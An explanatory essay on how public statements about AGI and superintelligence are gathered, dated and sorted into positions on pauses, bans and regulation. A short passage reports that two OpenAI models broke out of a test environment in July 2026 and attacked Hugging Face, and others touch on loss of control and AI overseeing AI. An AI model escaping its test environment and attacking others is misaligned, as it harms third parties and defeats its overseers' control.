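# Public statements on AGI and superintelligence: how they are collected, sorted into for and against, and read

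## AGI, superintelligence and the policies people argue about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people at essentially all of them. Company executives, researchers, campaigners and legislators argue in public about whether anyone should build such systems and what governments should do about the companies that are trying. Other people collect these statements and sort the speakers by whether they support or oppose a pause or a ban. The first difficulty in sorting them is vocabulary, since two people who say "AGI" may mean quite different systems.

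### Where speakers put AGI

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 conference paper on nanotechnology, but it drew little notice. It caught on in the early 2000s, when Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, suggested it to colleagues who wanted a name for systems that could handle many kinds of problem instead of one. Kahn (2026) recounts this history in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* and describes how companies later used the term. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." According to reporting that Kahn cites, OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft defined it instead as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

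Researchers have tried to define AGI more strictly. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others compared AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, and scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 57 percent. A Google DeepMind team that includes Legg wants a system to match the median adult in all ten faculties on the team's own list. That test is hard for AI that does superhuman mathematics but has a poor long-term memory.

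In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that AGI is a family of related concepts with no single threshold. Forecasts depend heavily on which concept people are asked about. In a 2023 survey they cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

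Public statements from 2026 have the same problem, and they usually don't include definitions. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said, "I think we've achieved AGI," and pointed out that Fridman "didn't say forever." Later he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero percent. Kahn notes that few researchers accept Fridman's test as a definition of AGI, so a collector who records only the headline will misclassify Huang's statement.

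In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, four academics at UC San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued more carefully for a similar-sounding conclusion, that current language models already are AGI by reasonable standards. Johnson, writing for the university, explains that they dropped requirements no individual person meets, such as perfect reliability or mastery of every subject. They set out three tiers of evidence: adequate conversation, expert performance (olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields) and revolutionary discovery. They argue that frontier models meet the first two and that few humans meet the third.

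On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, quotes him more cautiously, calling it "not unreasonable" to feel that the era has begun. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term," according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. "OpenAI says AGI is here" would therefore be a poor entry in any record, because Brockman said it as a personal belief and the launch materials make no such formal claim.

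Given a goal, Astra can fill in forms, build websites, and install and troubleshoot software largely by itself. OpenAI rates it as its first model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports its scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games with no instructions. Astra scored 99.9 percent when it could keep its reasoning between moves and 62.7 percent under the standard test, which wipes that memory. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, says the result does not prove AGI because the games are closed and rule-bound, unlike the world.

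Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, thinks AGI is still in the future. In October he said "It's soon" and estimated two to three years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) compares this with his December 2025 estimate of five to ten years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes one test he has proposed, which is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity unaided. Using that standard, Hassabis could agree with Brockman about everything Astra does and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

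Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning and now head of AMI Labs, told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris on September 16 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). He and Brockman would disagree under any shared definition. More generally, Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition.

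### Superintelligence

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 tentatively described it as an intellect that far outperforms people at thinking in "virtually all domains of interest." Müller and Bostrom (2016) quote this definition in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Kahn writes that most AI researchers treat AGI and superintelligence as separate milestones, though the two blur in public discussion. Kahn defines superintelligence more strictly than Bostrom does, as an AI smarter than all humans combined.

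Legislators have begun to write definitions too. Senator Bernie Sanders, announcing a bill in September to ban superintelligence, described it as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control," in a post that Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes. Bostrom's definition concerns only ability and leaves open whether people could control a superintelligence. Sanders's wording puts it beyond human control by definition, which makes it much easier to oppose.

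### Loss of control, AI that improves AI, and P(doom)

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines "loss of control" as a situation in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Extinction is one possible outcome. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition and adds that the severity would vary, with some cases ending in a lasting dystopia or the marginalization of humanity.

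Journalists use the phrase more loosely. Forlini writes that OpenAI "lost control" of two models in July 2026, when they broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then added monitoring and further isolated its training environments, so the episode falls well short of the report's definition, though Sanders cited it in support of a ban. Developers could also lose control more gradually. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and that the human operators may struggle to understand or verify the oversight.

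Recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI, is the main reason people expect superintelligence to follow AGI. If a machine of roughly human ability can do AI research, it can help build a better machine, which can do better research. An older name for a runaway version of this loop is an "intelligence explosion." Sarma and colleagues put the threshold of concern at systems that automate all or nearly all of AI research and development. Present models do part of that work. OpenAI said in February 2026 that one of its models had been "instrumental in creating itself," and it told reporters that Astra was its first model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training. No one knows how fast the loop would run, but people's estimates affect which policies they support. Someone who fears only superintelligence, and expects it within months of AGI, has a reason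 to want a halt before AGI.

P(doom) is slang for a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People often quote the number without saying by what date, on what assumptions, or whether "doom" includes a future in which humanity survives but no longer runs its own affairs. An early survey shows how much these details matter. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts to suppose that machines able to do most human jobs would exist at some point, and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, respondents gave 18 percent to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" and 13 percent to "on balance bad," which the paper's abstract combines as "one in three." The most-cited AI researchers gave 8 percent to catastrophe, and people who had attended conferences on AGI gave 24 percent. All these figures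 reflect the survey accurately, but only the 8 and 24 percent are close to what people now mean by P(doom) among an identifiable group.

People with the same P(doom) can also support different policies. At 10 percent, one person may call for a ban, while an executive may keep building the technology because they believe a less careful rival would otherwise build it first.

### The policies

Six policies cover most of the argument. They differ in what the law would require, and also in what developers could go on doing.

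| Policy | What its supporters ask for | What developers could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Faster building | Priority for speed; fewer obstacles to development | Everything they do now, sooner |
| Light rules | Voluntary commitments, or a few narrow duties | Nearly everything |
| Binding regulation | Legal duties with penalties | Whatever meets the rules |
| Pause | A halt to some AI development, for a time or until a condition holds | Work outside the paused category |
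| Conditional prohibition | A legal ban on developing superintelligence until stated conditions hold | AI short of superintelligence |
| Permanent ban | The same ban with no route to lifting it | AI short of superintelligence |

Current practice in the United States is near the light end of regulation. Forlini reports that OpenAI gave Astra to the government for review before release under a voluntary agreement whose details neither side has published. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the review comes with a disclaimer of any preclearance power and that Europe has no pre-release check. Hassabis argued for waiting, saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation," but he had also reportedly warned in Dublin that a serious security incident was likely within about two years unless governments and companies raised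 safety standards. A coder could therefore classify him as favoring either light rules or regulation, with a quotation to support each.

Others want firmer measures. Realtid's *OpenAI om sin nya modell* reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies and people connected to them have called for international rules and for technical systems that could control the pace of development. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called for slowing the race to build frontier models, which is less than a pause. A well-known open letter from 2023 asked for a six-month pause, and one from 2025 asked for a ban on superintelligence until it had public support and there was scientific consensus that it could be safe. Sanders wants both an immediate pause and a permanent ban.

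His pairing shows why the table is a poor measure of people's positions. A pause stops work that companies are doing now, while a ban on superintelligence forbids something nobody has built yet, so a person can consistently oppose the first and support the second. A person can also want AGI quickly but want development to stop there. Party affiliation doesn't predict positions well either. Axios notes that Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon both oppose data centers.

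Many of these choices involve what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma." Governments may pass useless or harmful rules if they act early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for better evidence. Both risks are real, so a speaker who concedes one of them has not yet taken a side.

### Who speaks, and who collects

Most of the statements come from executives, researchers, legislators and officials, and campaigners, and these groups overlap. Hassabis is a Nobel-winning scientist who also runs a company division. LeCun's verdict on language models is a researcher's judgment, but it also promotes AMI Labs, which is pursuing a different architecture. Statements can also serve purposes beyond expressing what the speaker believes. Kahn reports that some critics think companies like the word AGI because its vagueness makes hype easy, and Axios reports that others call talk of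 doom another form of hype for the industry. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. These purposes don't make the statements insincere, but they do make them weaker evidence of private belief than they appear to be.

Journalists collect statements to test one against another, as Kahn did with Huang's. Voters want to know what a candidate would do in office, and campaigns want to show that support for their proposal is broad or respectable. Scholars usually want to know how opinion is distributed. That was Müller and Bostrom's stated aim, and they could choose the wording because they were running a survey. They avoided "artificial general intelligence," which they thought would tie the questionnaire to one camp, and coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can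 do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human. One expert still asked what a typical human was. People who work from public statements cannot supply a definition at all, because the speakers have already chosen their own.

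## Choosing the question and the scale

People who sort public statements can't control how speakers define AGI, but they do choose the proposition, the exact sentence they record each speaker as being for or against. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against racing to superintelligence. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark (2025) writes that people often ask him whether he wants to accelerate or decelerate, and whether he is "a boomer or a doomer." Someone who wants medical AI quickly but never wants superintelligence would have to answer "both." If the proposition is instead "Governments should ban the development of superintelligence," two coders who read the same interview are at least judging the speaker's position on the same claim.

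### Forecasts, risks and policies

Collections of statements tend to mix three kinds of claim. "AGI will arrive by 2028" is a forecast, which will eventually turn out to be right or wrong. "Superintelligence could kill everyone" is a judgement of risk. "Congress should ban it" is a policy recommendation, which depends on forecasts and risks but also on values and guesses about what other countries would do.

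A person's forecast doesn't determine which policy they support. In 2026 Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports this alongside a response from Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who took such warnings as a reason for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Wang urged the industry to put safety first and leave its "default path." A collector who files both statements under "warnings about superintelligence" could easily count Wang as a supporter of the ban.

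Judgements of risk don't determine policy positions either. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have all mentioned chances of catastrophe of about 10 to 25 percent while their companies keep developing AI. Sources can also give different figures for the same person. The same paper puts Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, at about 50 percent, far above the executives, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists him at 10 to 20 percent, within their range. Both figures may be accurate, since Morris (2026) notes in *VET* that he has given 10, 20 and even 50 percent on different occasions.

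People with opposite forecasts can also support the same policy. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes researchers in "AI ethics" who favor regulation even though they think others have overstated how fast AI is progressing. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport dismisses superintelligence altogether, but he expects "more cyber mayhem" if the AI labs carry on as they are and thinks this harm is avoidable.

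Even two judgements of risk by the same person can point to opposite camps. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120 percent, so at least 20 percent agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a danger can be smaller than its publicists claim and still deserve attention. But a collector who found only one of the two remarks would misclassify the speaker about half the time.

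Field found that beliefs cluster. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to want AGI sooner, and those who expected it to become an uncontrollable agent tended to want more caution. But the links are weak. Field counted two beliefs as connected once their correlation reached 0.25, and a correlation of that size accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation between people, which is too little for a coder to infer someone's policy position from their forecast.

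### A ladder of propositions

A collector who chooses to ask about policy must also decide how strong a policy to ask about. The table below lists propositions from mild to severe and applies each to Nora Velk, an invented computer scientist. In an interview, Velk says that AGI is about five years away and that the risk of extinction deserves far more attention than it gets. She would require the largest developers to get a license. She thinks a pause would only help whoever ignored it, but that nobody should build superintelligence until scientists know how to control it.

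| Proposition | Velk (invented) | Basis in the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing extinction risk from AI should be a priority | For | She says it deserves far more attention |
| Governments should impose binding regulation on advanced AI | For | She wants licenses |
| Developers should pause work on more powerful AI | Against | She thinks rivals would ignore a pause |
| The law should ban superintelligence until scientists can control it | For | She says nobody should build it before then |
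| The law should ban superintelligence permanently | Against | Her "until" implies an end to the ban |

A newspaper that asked about a pause would call Velk an opponent, and a campaign that asked about a conditional ban would list her as a supporter, though her view is the same in both cases. Two of the entries also go slightly beyond her words. "Nobody should build" isn't quite a call for a law, and the only evidence that she opposes a permanent ban is one conjunction.

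Survey researchers call a set of statements a Guttman scale when anyone who accepts a stronger one also accepts all the weaker ones. These five propositions don't form a Guttman scale, because Velk rejects the pause but accepts the conditional ban. A coder therefore needs a statement from her on each proposition and can't infer her other positions from the most severe one she accepts.

Small changes to a proposition can also change who supports it. One commenter on Tegmark's post had signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk and would gladly have signed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence if its only condition were scientific consensus on safety. The call also required public support, and the commenter, citing Brexit, didn't trust the public to make the decision. Another, who apparently works at OpenAI, wanted thoughtful regulation but found "superintelligence" too vague to put into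 law and feared that a prohibition would drive development into secrecy. Both would count as "against," although the first accepts most of the proposal.

Polls could produce very different headlines about what Americans want, depending on the question chosen. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reports a US survey in which 73 percent supported robust regulation and 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, covering the same campaign, puts support for never developing superhuman AI at 30 percent.

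The Future of Life Institute also found that 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark restated this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence," which apparently counts everyone who didn't support the status quo as an opponent of the race, including people who were unsure or wanted only modest rules. The institute's fuller write-up, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, is more careful. It describes a public that sees promise in AI generally but is wary of systems meant to match or exceed top human experts.

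### What each scale loses

Yes-or-no questions are the easiest to count, but they leave no room for people who haven't decided. In an earlier survey of US voters, reported in PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, 63 percent agreed that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence, 16 percent disagreed and 21 percent didn't know. Leaving out the undecided raises support to about 80 percent.

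A for-or-against question also hides how close a decision was. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefed 3,610 registered voters on several AI policies and showed them arguments from both sides. They favored an international treaty against AI-controlled weapons. Yet the university reports that majorities of 60 to 64 percent had found the arguments against the treaty convincing, so many of the recorded supporters must have seen some merit in opposing it.

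A third option, abstention, solves part of this but groups very different people together. It can include a legislator who has never mentioned superintelligence, one who is torn, and one who thinks the question is a bad one. A collector can record "no statement found" separately from "declined to take a side," but published totals often combine the two in a single middle column.

A score from 0 to 100, which one project uses for members of Congress, shows degree and lets a collector rank people, but it is easy to misread because people with different views can get the same score. If each proposition on the ladder is worth 20 points, Velk scores 60. Someone who supports the priority, the regulation and the pause but opposes both bans also scores 60, though the two disagree about the pause and the conditional ban. Group averages can hide disagreement too. Field's respondents rated the statement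 that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about on a scale from 1 to 5, and the mean was 2.98, almost exactly neutral. But 42 percent of the whole sample agreed with the statement, and the mean was 3.18 among academics and 1.86 among safety researchers.

Field also asked when people should build AGI and offered four ordered answers: never, "eventually, but not soon," "soon, but not as fast as possible," and as fast as possible. This format is a decent compromise, since each answer states a position in words, unlike a score of 60. Still, someone who chose "eventually, but not soon" might want a legal ban for now or might only hope that companies will take their time.

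The remaining choice is to use more than one scale. Morris rates what people write about AI on three dimensions: whether they see it as good or bad, how capable they think it is, and how fast they expect it to develop and spread. "Doom" and "Denial," two of the four narratives Morris identifies, are both hostile to AI, but "Doom" treats it as powerful and improving fast, while "Denial" treats it as weak and slow to improve. A single scale from "for AI" to "against AI" would put Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, beside the linguist Emily Bender, who thinks the idea of machine intelligence is a con.

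Using separate axes takes more work and leaves more gaps, because few people have said something usable on every axis. It also produces no overall majority to report. Morris merges capability and speed to draw a simple two-by-two diagram, although the two diverge in one narrative, "Normalcy," the view that AI is an ordinary technology. The framework has no axis for policy. It also suits texts better than people, since Amodei appears under "Hype" for an optimistic essay and under "Doom" for signing the 2023 statement.

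### The argument against two camps

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, object to sorting people into camps at all. They begin with the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, which drew criticism from researchers who also wanted to restrain the AI industry. The public argument that followed seemed to have two sides, which they call Ethics and Alignment. The stereotype is that Ethics researchers worry about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers and think the industry exaggerates what AI can do, while Alignment researchers worry about extinction and take the industry's claims seriously.

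Some of the differences between the two camps are real. Bristow and colleagues think the main one may be how likely each camp considers AI that escapes human control. One camp also tends to prioritize protecting as many people as possible, including future generations, while the other tends to attend first to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. People also disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether AI companies gain from talk of extinction, and whether openly released models are dangerous, among other things, but their answers don't line up neatly with the two camps. The camps don't match political divisions neatly either, since the risk of uncontrollable AI has believers and doubters on both left and right.

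Bristow and colleagues use research on political conflict to explain why the sorting does damage. Once people's opinions fall into matching sets, each group stereotypes the other more easily, and fewer people are willing to say when their opponents have a point. The researchers recommend testing disputed claims empirically where possible and publicly admitting agreement with the other side.

Their argument is stronger against labeling people than against recording people's positions on a proposition. They say themselves that Ethics and Alignment researchers support many of the same policies, so a record of who favors binding regulation would group together researchers whom a list of camps would separate. They also give examples of mixed views without measuring how common these are, and Field's clusters suggest that views do group to some extent.

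Tegmark wants to split people into two camps, those who would race to superintelligence and try to do it safely and those who would not race. He argues that the 2023 statement attracted both and so hid their disagreement. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, replaces the camps with two projects: getting countries to stop the race, and making superintelligence go well if the race continues. Someone who thinks an international agreement would be safer but unlikely can support both. The reply also raises the concern that asking people which side they're on will discourage those working on the second project from endorsing the first. A collector can avoid most of that pressure by asking "Would you support an international agreement to stop the race?", which keeps the distinction Tegmark cares about without asking anyone to join a group.

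### Critics who put present harms first

Some of the industry's fiercest critics object to the extinction question itself. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher whom Google hired to study bias, left the company after it rejected her research on the dangers of large language models. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru calls claims of existential risk overblown. She accuses executives of advertising superintelligence to avoid discussing "faulty, unreliable systems," and of lobbying for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws. MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA* reports her complaint that politicians, including Sanders, now write bad laws because they respond too quickly to company announcements.

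In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender similarly argues that frightening talk distracts from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna mock Sanders for hosting a panel on AI's existential threat. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* presents the real dispute as one about framing rather than probabilities. Bender complains there that journalists treat industry insiders, boosters and doomers alike, as the experts and leave critics in a "sceptics box."

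If statements are sorted by whether they support a ban on superintelligence, no category fits Timnit Gebru well. "Against" would group her with investors who want no rules, "for" would group her with people she accuses of spreading hype, and "no position" would ignore her detailed views. She would be easy to place if the question were whether AI companies should be liable for harm.

These critics don't share a policy either. Sara Hooker, who co-founded the AI company Adaption, says in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that she worries more about misinformation and who gets access to AI. She calls a slowdown "largely a cosmetic statement," because capable models are already in use, and objects to a few large companies setting the pace for everyone. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), takes long-term risks seriously but thinks AGI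 gets too much attention when existing models already need governing.

The claim that talk of extinction is a distraction can be at least partly tested. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the argument from four effects such talk supposedly has: it increases hype and investment, helps executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, lets companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. They find little evidence for any of these effects. They argue that ChatGPT better explains the investment, and that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy without warning of extinction. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They concede that some trade-offs between present and future harms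 are likely.

Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer. The point about politicians is also out of date, because it predates Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence. Better evidence comes from an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes. People who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. This is evidence against the claim that existential risk distracts individual readers from current harms. But Gebru's complaint is mostly about legislators, and the experiment didn't measure how they spend their time or where research money goes.

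### Legislators still have to vote

A senator can reject the framing of a question in a speech, but if a bill reaches the floor, the choice is yes or no. One member might vote no because warnings of extinction sound like marketing, and another because regulation sounds like socialism, but both votes count equally against the bill. For anyone trying to predict or influence the result, a binary record is the useful one. Demanding a position also makes it harder for politicians to avoid taking one by expressing general concern about AI.

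This justifies a yes-or-no answer on the bill's actual text. Bills often bundle several measures, as Sanders's proposal does with a pause and a permanent ban. If Velk were in the Senate, she would oppose both measures but still want licenses and a conditional ban. A colleague who wanted only the pause would have to decide whether it was worth accepting the ban.

Pollsters have also combined a pause and a ban in one question. In September, Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of US voters agreed with the proposal to pause AI development until guardrails are in place and ban superintelligence completely. The figure doesn't show how many would support either measure alone. Likewise, a senator's vote against the combined bill counts only as a no to that bill. The entry for "pause" stays blank until the senator comments on a pause.

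## Finding, checking and dating statements

Most entries in a collection of positions start out blank. To fill one, a collector needs the person's own words on the proposition, with a date and a source that anyone can check. For many people no such words exist, and collectors have tried several workarounds, including having a language model invent quotes.

### Choosing the people before the quotations

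Searching for "superintelligence" and recording everyone who turns up finds only people who talk about it. Fixing the list of people first works better, using a rule such as "every member of the House" or "the chief executive of each of the ten largest AI developers," and then searching for each person. People who have said nothing then stay on the list as blanks. *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026) started from the full membership of Congress, so it could report that the search found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of the total.

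AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*, a wiki page from a research group that also surveys AI researchers, has a looser rule. Rick Korzekwa and Harlan Stewart, its main authors, argue that people who build AI often understand it best, may have seen systems that outsiders haven't, and make many of the decisions. Those are good reasons to want developers' views, but they don't define who counts as prominent. The page quotes nine people, none of them at a Chinese company. Korzekwa and Stewart tell readers to expect "strong selection bias" in the choice of both people and quotations.

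Search terms can bias the results too. Searching for a name with "extinction" tends to find warnings, and searching for it with "innovation" tends to find reassurance, so a collector should run the same terms for everyone and include some that would turn up the opposite view. News reports and newsletters are useful for learning that a statement exists, but the collector should take the wording from the transcript, the written testimony or the speaker's own page, because whoever quoted the statement chose which part to include.

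### One speech and three excerpts

On June 25, 2025, the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why the United States should lead in AI. The official transcript, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows how much the meaning of a quotation depends on where it starts and ends.

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, opened with a series of exhibits, including a stroke patient who could speak again thanks to AI, a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to get rid of his parents, and a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun. Then he played what he said was a clip from "The Matrix" and described it as the last of humankind fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control."

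The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, reproduces an excerpt by the commentator Peter Wildeford that includes those words but omits what came next. Wildeford thought Krishnamoorthi was treating a machine uprising as a literal possibility. A collector who had only this excerpt would count Krishnamoorthi among the people who fear that AI will escape human control.

In the transcript, Krishnamoorthi then defines AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. His next sentence begins, "China is making an all-out push to dominate AGI," and he warns that it will "surveil and suppress us at every turn." It isn't clear whether he means China's AGI or AGI in general. An AI army that has escaped everyone's control isn't working for Beijing, so the two fears are different, and they can lead to opposite policies. Someone who mainly fears Chinese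 AGI has a reason to want America to go faster. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, quotes the passage about China, and a collector who read only that would probably classify him as a China hawk.

Krishnamoorthi then mentions a report that OpenAI's chief scientist wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI, and says that neither American nor Chinese AI should come out "until we know it is safe." He announces the AGI Safety Act, a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and comply with the laws that apply to humans. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes only this part of the speech.

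So one short passage supplied three excerpts, and a reader could take their speaker for someone afraid of machines, someone afraid of China, or someone who wants a safety test for everybody. Only the last excerpt contains a policy. A workable rule is to read in both directions until the subject changes, which here means about 25 lines of transcript. A finished entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
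|---|---|
| Speaker | Raja Krishnamoorthi, Democrat of Illinois, ranking member of the committee |
| Date spoken | June 25, 2025 |
| Source | Official House transcript, lines 117 to 141 |
| Proposition | Developers should not release AGI until people know it is safe |
| Position | For, whether the AGI is American or Chinese |
| Context | Follows a warning about China's push to dominate AGI |
| Still blank | Pausing development; banning superintelligence |

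The last row matters because a rule about release leaves companies free to keep building. Krishnamoorthi might support a pause as well, but he didn't say so here.

Small differences in wording can also change the meaning. MeriTalk has AGI seeking "the surveillance to oppress us," which is garbled but harmless. But Thezvi, who worked from the YouTube video, has Krishnamoorthi closing with how to "prevent nightmares," while the official transcript has "prevent CCP nightmares," which identifies whose nightmares he meant. Official transcripts contain mistakes too. In this one, a witness discusses what to do if uncontrollable AI systems "appear eminent," when he surely said "imminent." If the reading of someone's position depends on a single word, somebody should check that word against the video.

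The testimony of Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, exists in two official versions. In the written text, Beall (2025) tells the committee that headlines about the race with China have partly woken people up to "the existential challenge in front of us." When he spoke, he called it "the strategic challenge." A search for "existential" would find only the written version of that sentence. Both versions are authentic, so the entry should record which one it uses.

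Beall would also be easy to misfile. He told the committee that there were two races, one with China for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, and one toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time." He wanted America to win the first, and said it must dominate "through deregulation and acceleration." For the second, he asked Congress to set up a classified program to measure the risk of losing control, and suggested narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close. The line about acceleration therefore belongs under a proposition about the race with China, though even an accurate quotation of it could be mistaken for a call to build as fast as possible.

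Some remarks from the hearing don't support any entry. Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could produce an independent superintelligence that the whole world would have to deal with. She seems to take the risk seriously, but she didn't propose a policy. Representative Dusty Johnson said that the day's testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members." Transformer cites this as a sign that Washington is waking up to AGI and its risks. According to thezvi, Johnson had also said that losing the race could trigger a global crisis, and had asked whether safety comes at the expense of speed. He may have meant that members were scared of AI, of China or of both.

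### What to do when nobody has said the sentence

YouCongress, an open-source polling site that Hector Perez Arenas introduced in 2024, originally used "digital twins" to fill gaps in the record of public statements. When someone created a poll, a language model wrote short opinions in the names of well-known people and voted on their behalf. Users could replace an invented opinion with a real quotation if they supplied a source. Public figures could log in to edit their twin's words or turn the twin off. If an answer looked wrong, a moderator could have the model write another.

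Perez Arenas expected the twins to be most accurate for people whose views are well documented and consistent, such as Greta Thunberg on climate change. That seems right, but real quotations are also easiest to find for those people. For someone who has never discussed a ban on superintelligence, the model can only extrapolate from their other opinions, and the result still reads like something they said. In September 2025 YouCongress replaced the twins with sourced quotations.

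Mistakes about public figures matter more on YouCongress than on an ordinary list, because users can delegate their votes. On any poll where a user hasn't voted, the site counts them as voting with the majority of their chosen delegates who have. Public figures can serve as delegates without visiting the site, and their quotations then determine their votes.

Suppose someone has misread one of the three quotations in favor and its author is against. The correct split is two for and three against, so the user's vote flips. If 200 users rely on the same five delegates, one misread quotation changes 200 votes. Perez Arenas has considered letting users inherit the votes of their delegates' delegates. This could spread a mistake further, though his concern is that it would make people's intentions less clear.

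The totals on such a site can combine people who answered the question, people whose delegates answered it, and public figures who may never have seen it. Perez Arenas first described the process as voting, then switched to "public opinion poll" when a reader suggested that politicians pay attention to polls. The new name is better, but a website's visitors are not a representative sample of the public. Since August 2025, users' votes have been private unless they add a comment explaining their choice. Only public votes are open to delegation, so people can read a voter's explanation before they delegate.

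FindingConsensus.AI also published guesses, but people made them and the site labeled them as estimates. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Finding Consensus* lists Nathan Young and Robert Gordon as the site's founders. They focused it on SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that the governor later vetoed. Its questions included whether the bill would reduce large risks, whether it would hamstring the AI industry, and how many companies' models it would cover within five years. Young's team read what people and organizations had written and estimated how each would answer.

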